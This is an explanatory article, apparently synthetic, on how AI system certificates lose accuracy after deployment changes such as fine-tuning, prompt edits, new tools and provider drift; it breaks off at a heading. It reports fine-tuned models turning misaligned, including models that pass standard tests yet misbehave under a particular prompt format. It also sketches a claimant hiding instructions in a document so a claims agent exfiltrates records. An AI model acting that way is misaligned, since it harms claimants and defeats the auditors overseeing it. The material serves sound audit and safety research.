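# Continuous Verification of AI Systems After a Third-Party Audit

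## What does a third-party certificate for an AI system say?

A third-party certificate for an AI system is a signed statement by an independent auditor that a named AI system met stated criteria at a stated time. Customers, investors, insurers and regulators rely on these certificates because they cannot check the system themselves. Its owner keeps much of the relevant detail confidential, and few buyers have the expertise to interpret it. Auditors have long done a similar job for company accounts and electrical goods, but the practice is young for AI. The owner of a certified AI system can usually change it in minutes, by editing a text file or switching a setting, and the certificate stays the same. How much the certificate is worth after such a change depends first on exactly what the auditor signed.

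### Models and systems

The large language models behind most current AI products consist of billions of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training sets the weights. Anyone who holds a finished model can shift its behaviour by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as an insurer's past claims. Engineers call this fine-tuning. It may overwrite the original weights, or it may leave them unchanged and produce an adapter, a separate file of extra weights that the software applies on top of the originals when it loads the model. An adapter is often less than a hundredth of the model's size but can still change its behaviour a good deal.

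A system is the model together with everything around it. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Tools are external functions the system can call, such as a database search or a payment, and permissions determine what it may read, change or spend through them. The model, system prompt, tools and permissions, along with input and output filters, any memory of earlier conversations and the serving software, make up the deployed configuration, which is everything that determines how the running system acts. The developer builds the model or system, the provider serves the model to others, and the deployer uses it in a product or organisation. These roles may belong to different firms or to one.

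A finding about a model does not carry over to the systems that contain it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal by more than forty researchers for how outsiders should examine AI companies. It gives the examples of a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window but may still contribute to harm inside a system that chains many tool calls, and a model with worrying abilities that may pose little risk behind strong controls.

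### Audits, certificates and attestations

A certificate is the signed conclusion of an audit. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Within an audit, they distinguish verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true (for example, that a company ran the tests it reported), from evaluation, which measures a property (for example, how often a system gives wrong answers).

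An attestation, in the technical sense, is signed evidence about a state: that a certain machine had a certain file loaded at a certain moment. A machine can produce one without anybody judging whether the state is a good one. Where the evidence covers one moment and no later one, it is a snapshot attestation. (Certification bodies use the word more loosely, for almost any formal statement that a product conforms to a rule.)

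Both kinds of statement usually depend on two pieces of cryptography. A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short string from it, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, changing one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a hash. An auditor can therefore identify a model of several hundred gigabytes in one line of text, without revealing anything useful about its contents. If the hash of today's file matches the recorded one, the files are identical. If it doesn't, the hash doesn't show how much has changed or whether the change matters, because an extra space in a prompt alters the hash as completely as rewriting the prompt would.

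A digital signature binds a text to its signer. The auditor holds a private key and publishes a matching public key; the private key produces the signature, and anyone can run a check of the form

Verify(public key, text, signature) → valid or invalid.

A valid result shows that the holder of the private key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. The check doesn't use the AI system or today's date as input, so the result will be the same next year even if the company has replaced the whole system. Establishing whether the text was true, and whether it still is, requires other evidence.

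### One certificate, line by line

Take an invented insurer. It uses an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over several steps and calls tools along the way, to read incoming claims and recommend a settlement to a human claims handler. On 1 March an auditor certifies that this claims agent meets a published set of criteria for accuracy and for the handling of claimants' data. The certificate identifies the agent as follows:

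- **Weights:** a hash of the model's weight file.
- **Adapters:** none.
- **System prompt:** a hash of its text.
- **Tools:** policy lookup, claim-history search, document reader, repair-cost estimator, letter drafter.
- **Permissions:** read-only access to one database, the insurer's claims records.

Anyone with a copy of the weight file can use the hash of the weights to check whether it is the file on the certificate. The hash doesn't show whether the insurer's servers are running that file, since the insurer could keep it on a disk and load another. Ruling this out requires evidence from the serving machine itself, such as a hardware-signed report of which software it loaded (remote attestation). The line on the certificate also omits whether the auditor or the insurer computed the hash.

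The certificate needs an entry on adapters because an adapter doesn't change the weight file, so the hash would match with or without one. The entry states that there was no adapter, which the auditor can't confirm by hashing a file. The auditor either inspected the serving set-up on the day and found no adapter, or accepted the insurer's word.

Hashing the system prompt commits the insurer to its wording while keeping that wording private. Only someone who has the prompt can check it against the hash, so a claimant or regulator without the text must rely on someone else to verify this line of the certificate. Many deployers write the prompt as a template into which software inserts the date, the customer's name or an extract from the policy. A hash of the template does not cover these insertions.

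The tool names show how many tools the agent had and what the insurer called them, but not what code the tools ran. If the repair-cost estimator calls another company's service, that company can rewrite the service without the tool's name changing. A careful auditor would add a version number or hash for each tool, which would help with the insurer's own code but less with software on another company's servers.

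Read-only access means the agent cannot alter or delete claims records through that account, but it does not limit disclosure. An agent that can read every claimant's medical report can copy a passage from one into a letter to somebody else. The line about read-only access also does not describe what the database will contain in a month.

The certificate has no line for some parts of the deployed configuration. Brundage and colleagues list filters, routing between several models, memory, retrieval sources and monitoring thresholds among the settings that shape a system's real behaviour. A reader cannot tell whether the auditor examined these and found nothing worth recording, or never examined them. The certificate also does not cover any other AI system the insurer runs. Brundage and colleagues use "portfolio blindness" to describe the mistake of auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved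 system and treating the result as representative of the company.

All five lines identify the agent. The separate finding that it met the criteria rests on the auditor's tests. If those tests missed that the agent recommends too little for claims written in poor English, an agent that matches every line of the certificate will still do so. A perfect match proves that the agent is unchanged in the listed respects, but it gives the finding no more support than it had on 1 March. Financial auditors have faced this kind of misunderstanding for decades. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent gap between the public's belief that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud and the more modest job that auditors take on.

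### Management systems, products and models

Many certificates with "AI" in their title contain nothing like these five lines, because the auditor examined something other than a running system. The most established kind covers an organisation's management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews by which it governs its use of AI. The international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. UKAS, the British body that accredits certifiers, gave its first accreditation for such certificates to the British Standards Institution (BSI), which both publishes standards and sells assessments against them. If the insurer held one, its customers would know that it has a working procedure for governing AI, but not which model handles their claims.

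BSI's newer services focus more closely on the AI system itself. On 14 October 2026 it announced three schemes, which Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes. The schemes differ in what BSI examines and what the customer receives.

According to Biometric Update, BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* tests an organisation's finished language-model application, including its data, prompts, retrieval systems and guardrails, and the measures include correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries. The customer receives an independent evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. This would suit the claims agent's written recommendations quite well, but those measures all concern text, and an agent can also do damage through its tools.

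BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* evaluates how well a company identifies and controls the risks of "a specific AI product, model, module or system". BSI assesses this against the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 23894. Successful applicants get a certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark. Although the certificate is for a specific product, it covers how the company manages that product's risks and does not measure how the product behaves.

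The remaining scheme follows a legal procedure under the EU AI Act, which classes certain biometric systems as high-risk, including those for remote identification and emotion recognition. The assessor reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* advertises "accredited CE certification" for these systems, but a buyer could easily confuse accreditation with designation as a Notified Body, the status BSI needs before it can issue the formal certificate. Biometric Update reports that the service is a pilot and that BSI is still working toward designation. Until then, the service only helps companies prepare.

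Third parties also issue statements about models. BSI's *AI Performance* (2025) offers a confirmation letter stating that BSI has tested a company's AI models against numerical measures of performance, robustness and fairness. The existing scheme most similar to the claims agent's certificate is probably AIUC-1, which combines adversarial testing of AI agents with a structured audit. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* covers only the part of AIUC-1 on governance, policies and operational controls.

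These certificates follow no common template. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for firms that audit AI management systems, applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001, as Esther Mallowah of the accountants' institute ICAEW stresses in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*. She adds that no comprehensive framework for AI assurance exists. A general guide to designing certification schemes for AI systems was still out for public comment in the autumn of 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026). Readers of a certificate therefore have to find out what the auditor examined and against which criteria, because they cannot infer either from the word "certified".

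### What the auditor was allowed to see

Two certificates with identical wording can rest on very different evidence, depending on the auditor's access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is complete, so the auditor can inspect the model's internal activity and fine-tune the model.

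Shallow access mainly produces false negatives, in which the auditor misses dangerous abilities. Safety filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and an auditor who cannot switch them off may mistake a refusal for an inability. Auditors can also have too little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

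The claims agent's auditor can personally vouch only for the certificate entries that their access lets them check. An auditor with black-box access can test the agent's recommendations and report the error rate, but cannot hash the weights or look for adapters, and would have to copy both entries from what the insurer supplied. If the insurer rents its model from a provider, it may never have seen the weight file either.

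Brundage and colleagues turn such differences into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each indicating how far outsiders should trust an audit's conclusions. Each level adds to the access given at the level below. They warn that their cost figures are rough estimates. The readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Readiness as of January 2026 |
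|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
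| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit can find glaring faults and abilities that standard tests bring out, but it will miss deliberate concealment and gaps between what the documents describe and what staff do. The paper describes this level as the peak of current practice. It lists, among the first examples of it, the evaluation organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work.

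AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This is the lowest level at which someone independently confirms that the certificate applies to the deployed system. The auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

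The paper describes the two upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Under AAL-3, auditors would monitor the company continuously over several years, and certifications would degrade automatically when something material changed. This should catch most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself. AAL-4 is meant to address that kind of deception, with assurance strong enough for an arms-control treaty, and would use hardware attestation and destructive testing of sample chips.

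The scale does not fit the insurer exactly, because Brundage and colleagues wrote it for companies that develop the most capable models, not for firms that only deploy them. They note that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on, which an insurer can seldom arrange. The levels still help a reader judge how far to trust a single line of the certificate. At AAL-1, "adapters: none" is little more than the insurer's own claim. Trusting that line even if the insurer had the skill and motive to corrupt the monitoring would require an AAL-4 audit, which nobody could carry out in January 2026.

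## What can change after the audit, and which findings does each change undermine?

Suppose somebody changes one part of the claims agent on 2 March, the day after the auditor signed the certificate. Depending on the part, the change can undermine some findings and leave others intact. Accuracy findings concern how often the agent's recommendations are right. Conduct findings concern whether it refuses improper requests, treats claimants alike and tells the truth. Data-handling findings concern who receives which information, and findings about reach concern the worst the agent could do through its tools if it went wrong.

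The table lists who can change each part and which findings each change puts in doubt. The third column assumes that someone hashes the weight file the server actually loads.

| Part changed | Who can change it | Would the weights hash change? | Findings in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, including fine-tuning that overwrites them | Developer or provider; deployer if it hosts the model | Yes | Accuracy, conduct, data handling |
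| Adapter | Anyone with fine-tuning access | No, unless someone merges it into the weights | Accuracy and conduct, also outside the trained task |
| Compression (quantisation) | Whoever serves the model | Only if a compressed file replaces the original | Accuracy in close cases; conduct |
| Serving software and settings | Whoever serves the model | No | Accuracy, consistency of answers |
| System prompt | Deployer; sometimes the provider adds text | No | Accuracy, conduct, data handling |
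| Safety filters | Provider or deployer | No | Conduct, data handling |
| Retrieval data and memory | Deployer's staff, users, outside authors of documents | No | Accuracy, conduct, data handling |
| Routing between models | Provider or deployer | No | All findings, for requests that go to another model |
| Tools | Deployer; the tool's supplier | No | Reach, data handling, accuracy |
| Permissions | Deployer's administrators; owners of connected systems | No | Reach, data handling |

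For the claims agent, the weights hash is dependable for only one of the ten rows. The certificate's other entries relate to the prompt, adapters, tools and permissions, so it doesn't cover the remaining five rows at all.

### Compression, prompts, data and routing

Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. If those run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, weights of 0.34 and 0.27 both become 0.3. (Engineers usually reduce these errors by setting a separate scale for each small group of weights.) Most answers stay the same, but where the model gave two words almost equal probability, the rounding can change which one it chooses. An average accuracy score may not reveal these changes, since the agent will now get some claims right that it used to get wrong. Many serving programs can compress the original file as they load it, in which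 case the file on disk still matches the certificate.

The serving software also controls the temperature, which sets how random each word choice is, and the maximum length of the input. If an engineer lowers that maximum to save money, the software may cut the last pages off a long claim file. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the temperature substantially affected safety test scores.

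A system prompt can add abilities as well as rules. In the Apollo Research proposal *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues imagine a model with no skill in cyberattacks whose prompt contains the documentation for attack software. The system may then be able to carry out attacks, because the model can learn from text in its prompt. They conclude that a change of prompt could alter a deployed system enough to warrant a repeat audit. In the insurer's case, one added sentence telling the agent to keep settlements near last year's average could lower thousands of recommendations.

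Relaxing a filter does not change the model, but it lets more of the model's bad output through, including output the auditor never saw if they tested only with the filter on.

Retrieval data is harder to verify because it changes in normal use. The agent searches a database of past claims that grows whenever a handler closes a case, so a hash of it would be out of date within the hour. The auditor can examine who may add records and how the agent responds to bad ones, but this gives weaker assurance than checking the records. Memory raises the same problem, because a correction that a handler gives the agent on Monday may affect another claimant on Tuesday.

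With routing, the certified model can be present and unmodified but handle little of the work. Say it errs on 2% of claims, and the insurer adds a cheaper model that errs on 6%. If a router sends three-quarters of claims to the cheaper model, the overall error rate is

0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 6% = 5%.

The certificate's figure would still be true of the model it names.

### Fine-tuning

The insurer might reasonably want to train the agent on last year's settled claims. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produces an adapter. For a table of weights W, the training produces two much thinner tables, A and B, and the software then uses

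W′ = W + s·B·A

in place of W, where s is a fixed scaling number. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights. At a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 524,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Their product is a full-sized table all the same, and adding it can shift every one of the 67 million weights. The model uses those weights for everything it does, so nothing in the method confines the effect to claims.

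In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how far such an effect can spread. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. They then asked the model eight unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original model according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Some of these answers were violent or favoured AI enslaving humans. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

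Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One had secure answers to the same requests. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second was harmless because a model can make sense of the insecure answers without assuming bad intentions.

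The 20% figure is on the high side. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In their own replication, Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 prompts to compare each model's insecure-code version with a version trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, most strongly on a test of deception, where the rate rose by 23.1 percentage points. Of 12 open models, only two showed the effect in both training runs, and another three showed it in one. The two runs differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance choices in training.

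Both of the consistently affected open models had more than 200 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size predicts the risk. I̶t would be convenient if an insurer with a small model could stop worrying, but Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, scoring each as

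(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so that 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. The average ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, a model with about half as many weights. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score, and the low Qwen score may reflect an adapter that reached only some of the model's components. None of the eight models was above 70 billion weights, so the study doesn't test the 200-billion threshold. It does undermine any assumption that small models are safe.

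Domingues and colleagues also found that a single misalignment score can miss an important change in behavior. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, but their average discrimination score rose by 0.18. An auditor who re-ran only those eight questions on a newly tuned claims agent could therefore report no problem even though the agent had begun to treat some claimants worse.

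Dubiński and colleagues show that a fine-tuned model can pass standard tests and still give misaligned answers under certain prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With insecure code at 20% of the data, under 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to fill in a template and format the answer as a string of Python code, which resembled the insecure examples. So an adapter may pass the audit and start giving misaligned answers months later, when someone edits the output format in the system prompt. The hashes of the weights and the adapter would still match.

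These results matter for certificates that permit "minor" fine-tuning without a fresh audit. Adapter size is a poor test of what is minor, since Schreiber and Goldstein used rank-32 adapters and so did Domingues and colleagues. The amount of training is not much better. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps with no measurable misalignment, but became misaligned as training continued. Approving the training recipe in advance also fails, because three models became misaligned on one seed and not on the other. The remaining option is to test the specific adapter the insurer plans to use. The auditor would record its hash, repeat both the conduct and accuracy tests, and include prompts that resemble the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) supports including those prompts, because it found that misalignment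 across twelve settings was stronger on prompts closer to the training data, with closeness measured by the base model's internal activity.

An insurer should draw only limited conclusions from these experiments, because most of them used deliberately bad answers. When Domingues and colleagues trained the same models on the same prompts with good answers, the scores stayed near zero. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* says that this failure is induced by training and is not a spontaneous change in the commercial models most people use.

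Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data contains no harmful examples. *SafeTune* (2026) reviews work in which training on standard instructions made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. This does not always happen. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall difference in safety, with seven of the medical models having lower violation rates.

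None of these studies trained models on insurance claims. The nearest case is probably in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), where a model tuned on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time on prompts from other domains. An insurer's records could be bad without anyone intending it, for instance if handlers had routinely underpaid one group of claimants. The agent could certainly learn to underpay that group too, but whether the effect would spread to its other behaviour is an open question.

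### Tools and permissions

A new tool can make an agent more dangerous without changing its weights. Sharkey and colleagues explain this using affordances, which are a system's available resources and opportunities for affecting the world. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with its current affordances. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it can obtain itself. They give the example of a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator. Adding a tool expands a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute capabilities.

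The claims agent has a tool that drafts letters, which a human handler reads and sends. If one draft in 1,000 includes a detail from another claimant's medical report, handlers catch 95% of these, and the agent writes 20,000 letters a year, there will be 20 bad drafts and one disclosure a year. Suppose the insurer then adds a tool that sends the letters directly. An auditor who repeated the drafting test would get the same result, because the model's error rate hasn't changed, but disclosures would rise from one a year to 20.

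A new tool can also create risks in combination with existing ones. The claims agent can read confidential records, and its document reader takes in text written by claimants. A dishonest claimant could hide an instruction in an uploaded document telling the agent to fetch other people's records and send them to an address. In March, the agent might have obeyed and still done little harm, because it had no way to send anything. The email tool lets it send the records. Someone reviewing that tool alone would see an ordinary mail program, so the review has to cover what the agent can do with all its tools together.

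Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend auditing decisions to expand a system's affordances. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) would have auditors assess the risk of each proposed change, including new tools and internet access. Sharkey and colleagues treat capabilities and affordances as independent, so an increase in either calls for more auditing. They also count the number of people a system interacts with as an affordance. If the insurer opened the claims agent to the public, the agent would need to be re-examined even if every entry in the table stayed the same.

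Sharkey and colleagues' argument is conceptual. They wrote it with catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems in mind, and they put safety ahead of cost. An insurer that had to call in an auditor for every new tool would soon stop adding tools or stop reporting them. Some changes, such as removing write access, reduce the possible damage, though removing the repair-cost estimator could hurt accuracy. The case for reviewing additions seems strong when they open a new route to people, money or data.

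A little experimental evidence suggests that access matters more than the choice of model. *SafetyDrift* (2026) ran two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, as agents on the same kinds of task. Both broke the safety rules in 60% of data-handling runs, but in system administration the rates were 2% and 0%. This fits the idea that the task and the tools drive the violations, but the evidence is weak because Haiku had only 19 runs and both models came from one company.

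Changes to permissions can be even harder to notice than changes to tools. During a reorganisation, a database administrator who has never heard of the claims agent may give its account a broader role. The tool keeps its name and code, but the agent can now edit records it could previously only read. The agent's access can also grow while its role stays the same. If the insurer moves its fraud investigations into the claims database, the agent can read a large new body of confidential files, even though "read-only access to one database" is still accurate.

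### When the documents are wrong

An organisation can misstate a system's permissions without meaning to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes such a case. Anthropic had been testing its Claude models in environments run by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports Anthropic's explanation that the two companies had misunderstood each other.

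The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic says that neither company knew of the misconfiguration until July. Anthropic found it by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, after OpenAI had disclosed a breach that occurred during its own tests. This is Anthropic's account of its own mistake, and at the time of publication Anthropic was still discussing an independent review with METR.

These were test environments, so no certificate lapsed. But an auditor who relied on documents would have missed the error, because the prompt stated the permission, the people responsible believed it, and a hash of the prompt would have matched. Only trying to connect to the internet from the machine itself, or checking its network logs, would have exposed the error. Anthropic lists both kinds of check among the measures that could have helped: validating every internet path before the tests began, and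 monitoring the logs in real time. For the claims agent, the equivalent is to try to edit a dummy record through the agent's own account, and to repeat the attempt after any change to the database.

The models in these tests also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products, which is normal when the purpose is to measure what a model can do. An auditor must therefore record whether the filters were on during testing, or readers may apply the result to a system that differs from the one tested.

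Apollo Research has deployment audits look for excessive access that someone granted deliberately and security audits look for access granted by accident, a division that suits this problem. Asking the insurer which tools it has approved would help only with deliberately granted access.

### Maintenance, provider changes and substitution

The table sorts changes by the part of the system they affect, but the right remedy depends more on who knew about the change and what they intended. For example, the same quantisation step can occur in three different situations.

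In the first case, the insurer's own engineers compress the model as routine maintenance, to fit it on cheaper hardware. They know what they did and have no reason to hide it, so the insurer can require them to log each change, test it before release and tell the auditor when it affects a certified finding. Mistakes here are mostly errors of judgement, such as when an engineer thinks of compression as a hardware matter and doesn't realise that it can affect an accuracy finding. A table like the one above, agreed with the auditor in advance, would help.

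In the second, the insurer rents the model and the provider compresses it. The provider may regard this as its own routine maintenance, but the insurer never hears of it and has nothing to log. Its certificate can become inaccurate while everyone at the insurer follows the rules. A better change log won't fix that. The insurer needs a contract that obliges the provider to give notice, a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and a set of past claims that it runs through the agent regularly to see whether the answers have shifted. (Researchers have measured such shifts in commercial models.)

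In the third case, deliberate substitution, a firm shows the auditor the full model and then serves the compressed one to save money, while claiming that nothing has changed. Notices and change logs don't help, because the firm hiding the change also writes them. A fixed set of test questions is weak too, since a firm that recognises them can send them to the full model and everything else to the compressed one. The auditor needs evidence that the firm can't easily fake, such as tests that look like normal customer traffic, or a hardware-signed report of what the serving machine loaded.

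## How soon does an audit result stop describing the deployed system?

An audit result can go out of date within weeks. If a company rents its model, the provider decides when this happens. The insurer could leave its prompt, tools and permissions unchanged after 1 March and still be running a different agent by the summer. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured this by running the same fairness audit three times over 13 months on commercial models from five providers.

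Facchini distinguishes two causes of outdated audit results. Version drift is a change in how a provider serves the same model, such as new infrastructure, a new safety filter or different default settings. Product drift is a change in the model itself, which happens when the provider retires it, replaces it or redirects requests to another one. A customer's software selects a model by sending an identifier, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, with every request. After version drift or a redirect, the software can keep sending the same identifier with no sign that the system has changed.

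*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a test of whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its working and called almost every number composite, which scores about 50% on a list that is half primes. But OpenAI offered the March and June versions under separate dated names, so the study measured the difference between two releases and couldn't show whether a model's behaviour stays the same under one fixed name.

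### One audit, repeated

Facchini's test imitates a venture capital fund that uses a language model to screen startups. The prompt gives the model the role of an experienced investor, describes a language-learning app, and provides the founder's name and university. The model answers whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the name and university vary. The 36 names each signal a gender and one of six origins. Three of the six universities are elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three are not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining names and universities gives 216 founders, and each model judged every founder 25 times, for 5,400 requests per run.

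The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The second, exactly a year later, covered the only one of those four models still available, the successors to all four, and a model from Anthropic. On 18 and 19 October 2026, Facchini repeated the test and added five other startup pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 requests.

The main measure is the elite premium, the extra money a model gives to founders from elite universities. Facchini uses it because it is large enough to track over time, and doesn't claim that it is unfair. The table gives the average premium for each model from the first round and for its successor, counting unfunded founders as receiving zero.

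| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Successor | Premium, original | Premium, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-4.1 | Still served; shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | gpt-5.6-sol | €12,966* | €24,987 |
| Google gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | gemini-3.7-flash | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its host, Together AI, withdrew it from the service used for the audit on 14 May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 |
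| Mistral mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | mistral-large-2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

*Measured in September 2026, on the same day as its successor. The other three originals date from September 2025.

Three of the four models disappeared eight to nine months after the audit. A one-year certificate would still have been valid when they did. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for the same period.

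### The same name a year later

Only gpt-4.1 could be tested twice under the same identifier. That identifier includes a date, which providers use to mark a version they intend to keep fixed. The 2025 and 2026 prompt files are byte-for-byte identical, so any difference in the results must come from OpenAI's side or from chance.

The elite premium, the gap between the two groups' averages, fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Standardised by dividing it by the spread of the amounts, it fell from 0.47 to 0.37. Other effects changed more. The model favoured founders with French names over those with white American names by 0.30 in 2025, but didn't favour them in 2026. Its penalty for having studied in Britain shrank by 79%. A joint test of all nine effects that Facchini tracked gave p = 0.005, so chance alone would rarely produce so different a pattern. When the same model ran again five weeks later,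 its elite premium was almost unchanged at 0.38.

This is decent evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weak evidence about any one effect. The 5,400 requests reuse 36 names, so a model's odd reaction to one name can look like a reaction to a whole group. Under a stricter test that treats each name as a single case and corrects for testing nine effects at once, no individual change is significant. That test would probably miss a drop of 0.10, because even before that correction it can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.18 or more. The software didn't log which model answered in 2025, and the answers alone can't show whether OpenAI changed how it serves gpt-4.1 or put another model behind the name without announcing it, so Facchini offers version drift as an interpretation.

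How much the change matters depends on what the auditor wrote. "The model gives more money to elite founders" was still true in 2026, but "the premium is €16,950" and "the model favours French founders" were no longer true.

### Changes within weeks

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed more in the five weeks between the last two rounds than gpt-4.1 had in a year. Its standardised premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the gap in euros nearly doubled. This change passes the strict test, but Facchini repeated each model only once, so it is unclear whether the change was lasting or ordinary variation. Three other models showed no detectable change over the same weeks. The premium for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol appeared to halve, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had changed almost as much between the first and second halves of the model's September run.

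Daily measurements show that some changes are temporary. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days and found three changes in the services that were barely visible or invisible on screen. On 27 September, the judgments of Mistral's chatbot became markedly less certain and stayed that way. The main visible sign was a renamed menu option. Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral judgments on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. On those days, at its highest effort setting, it scored 14% of presidential actions as having no material effect, against 2.5% or less on other days. It returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

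An auditor who tested Opus 5 that week would have recorded behaviour that was gone the following week. But Vasilyev doesn't know the cause, and singled out those five days only after seeing the data. The systems tested were also consumer chat apps, which give the customer less control over the version than a dated identifier does.

Undated model names are less stable than dated ones because developers can point them at updated versions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 under an undated name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI has acknowledged such changes by publishing separate safety results for GPT-5 as released in August 2025 and as updated that October, according to *A pragmatic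 classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Substituting an entirely different model seems rarer. *Forty Questions* (2026) checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and identified 92 as the advertised model.

### What a successor inherits

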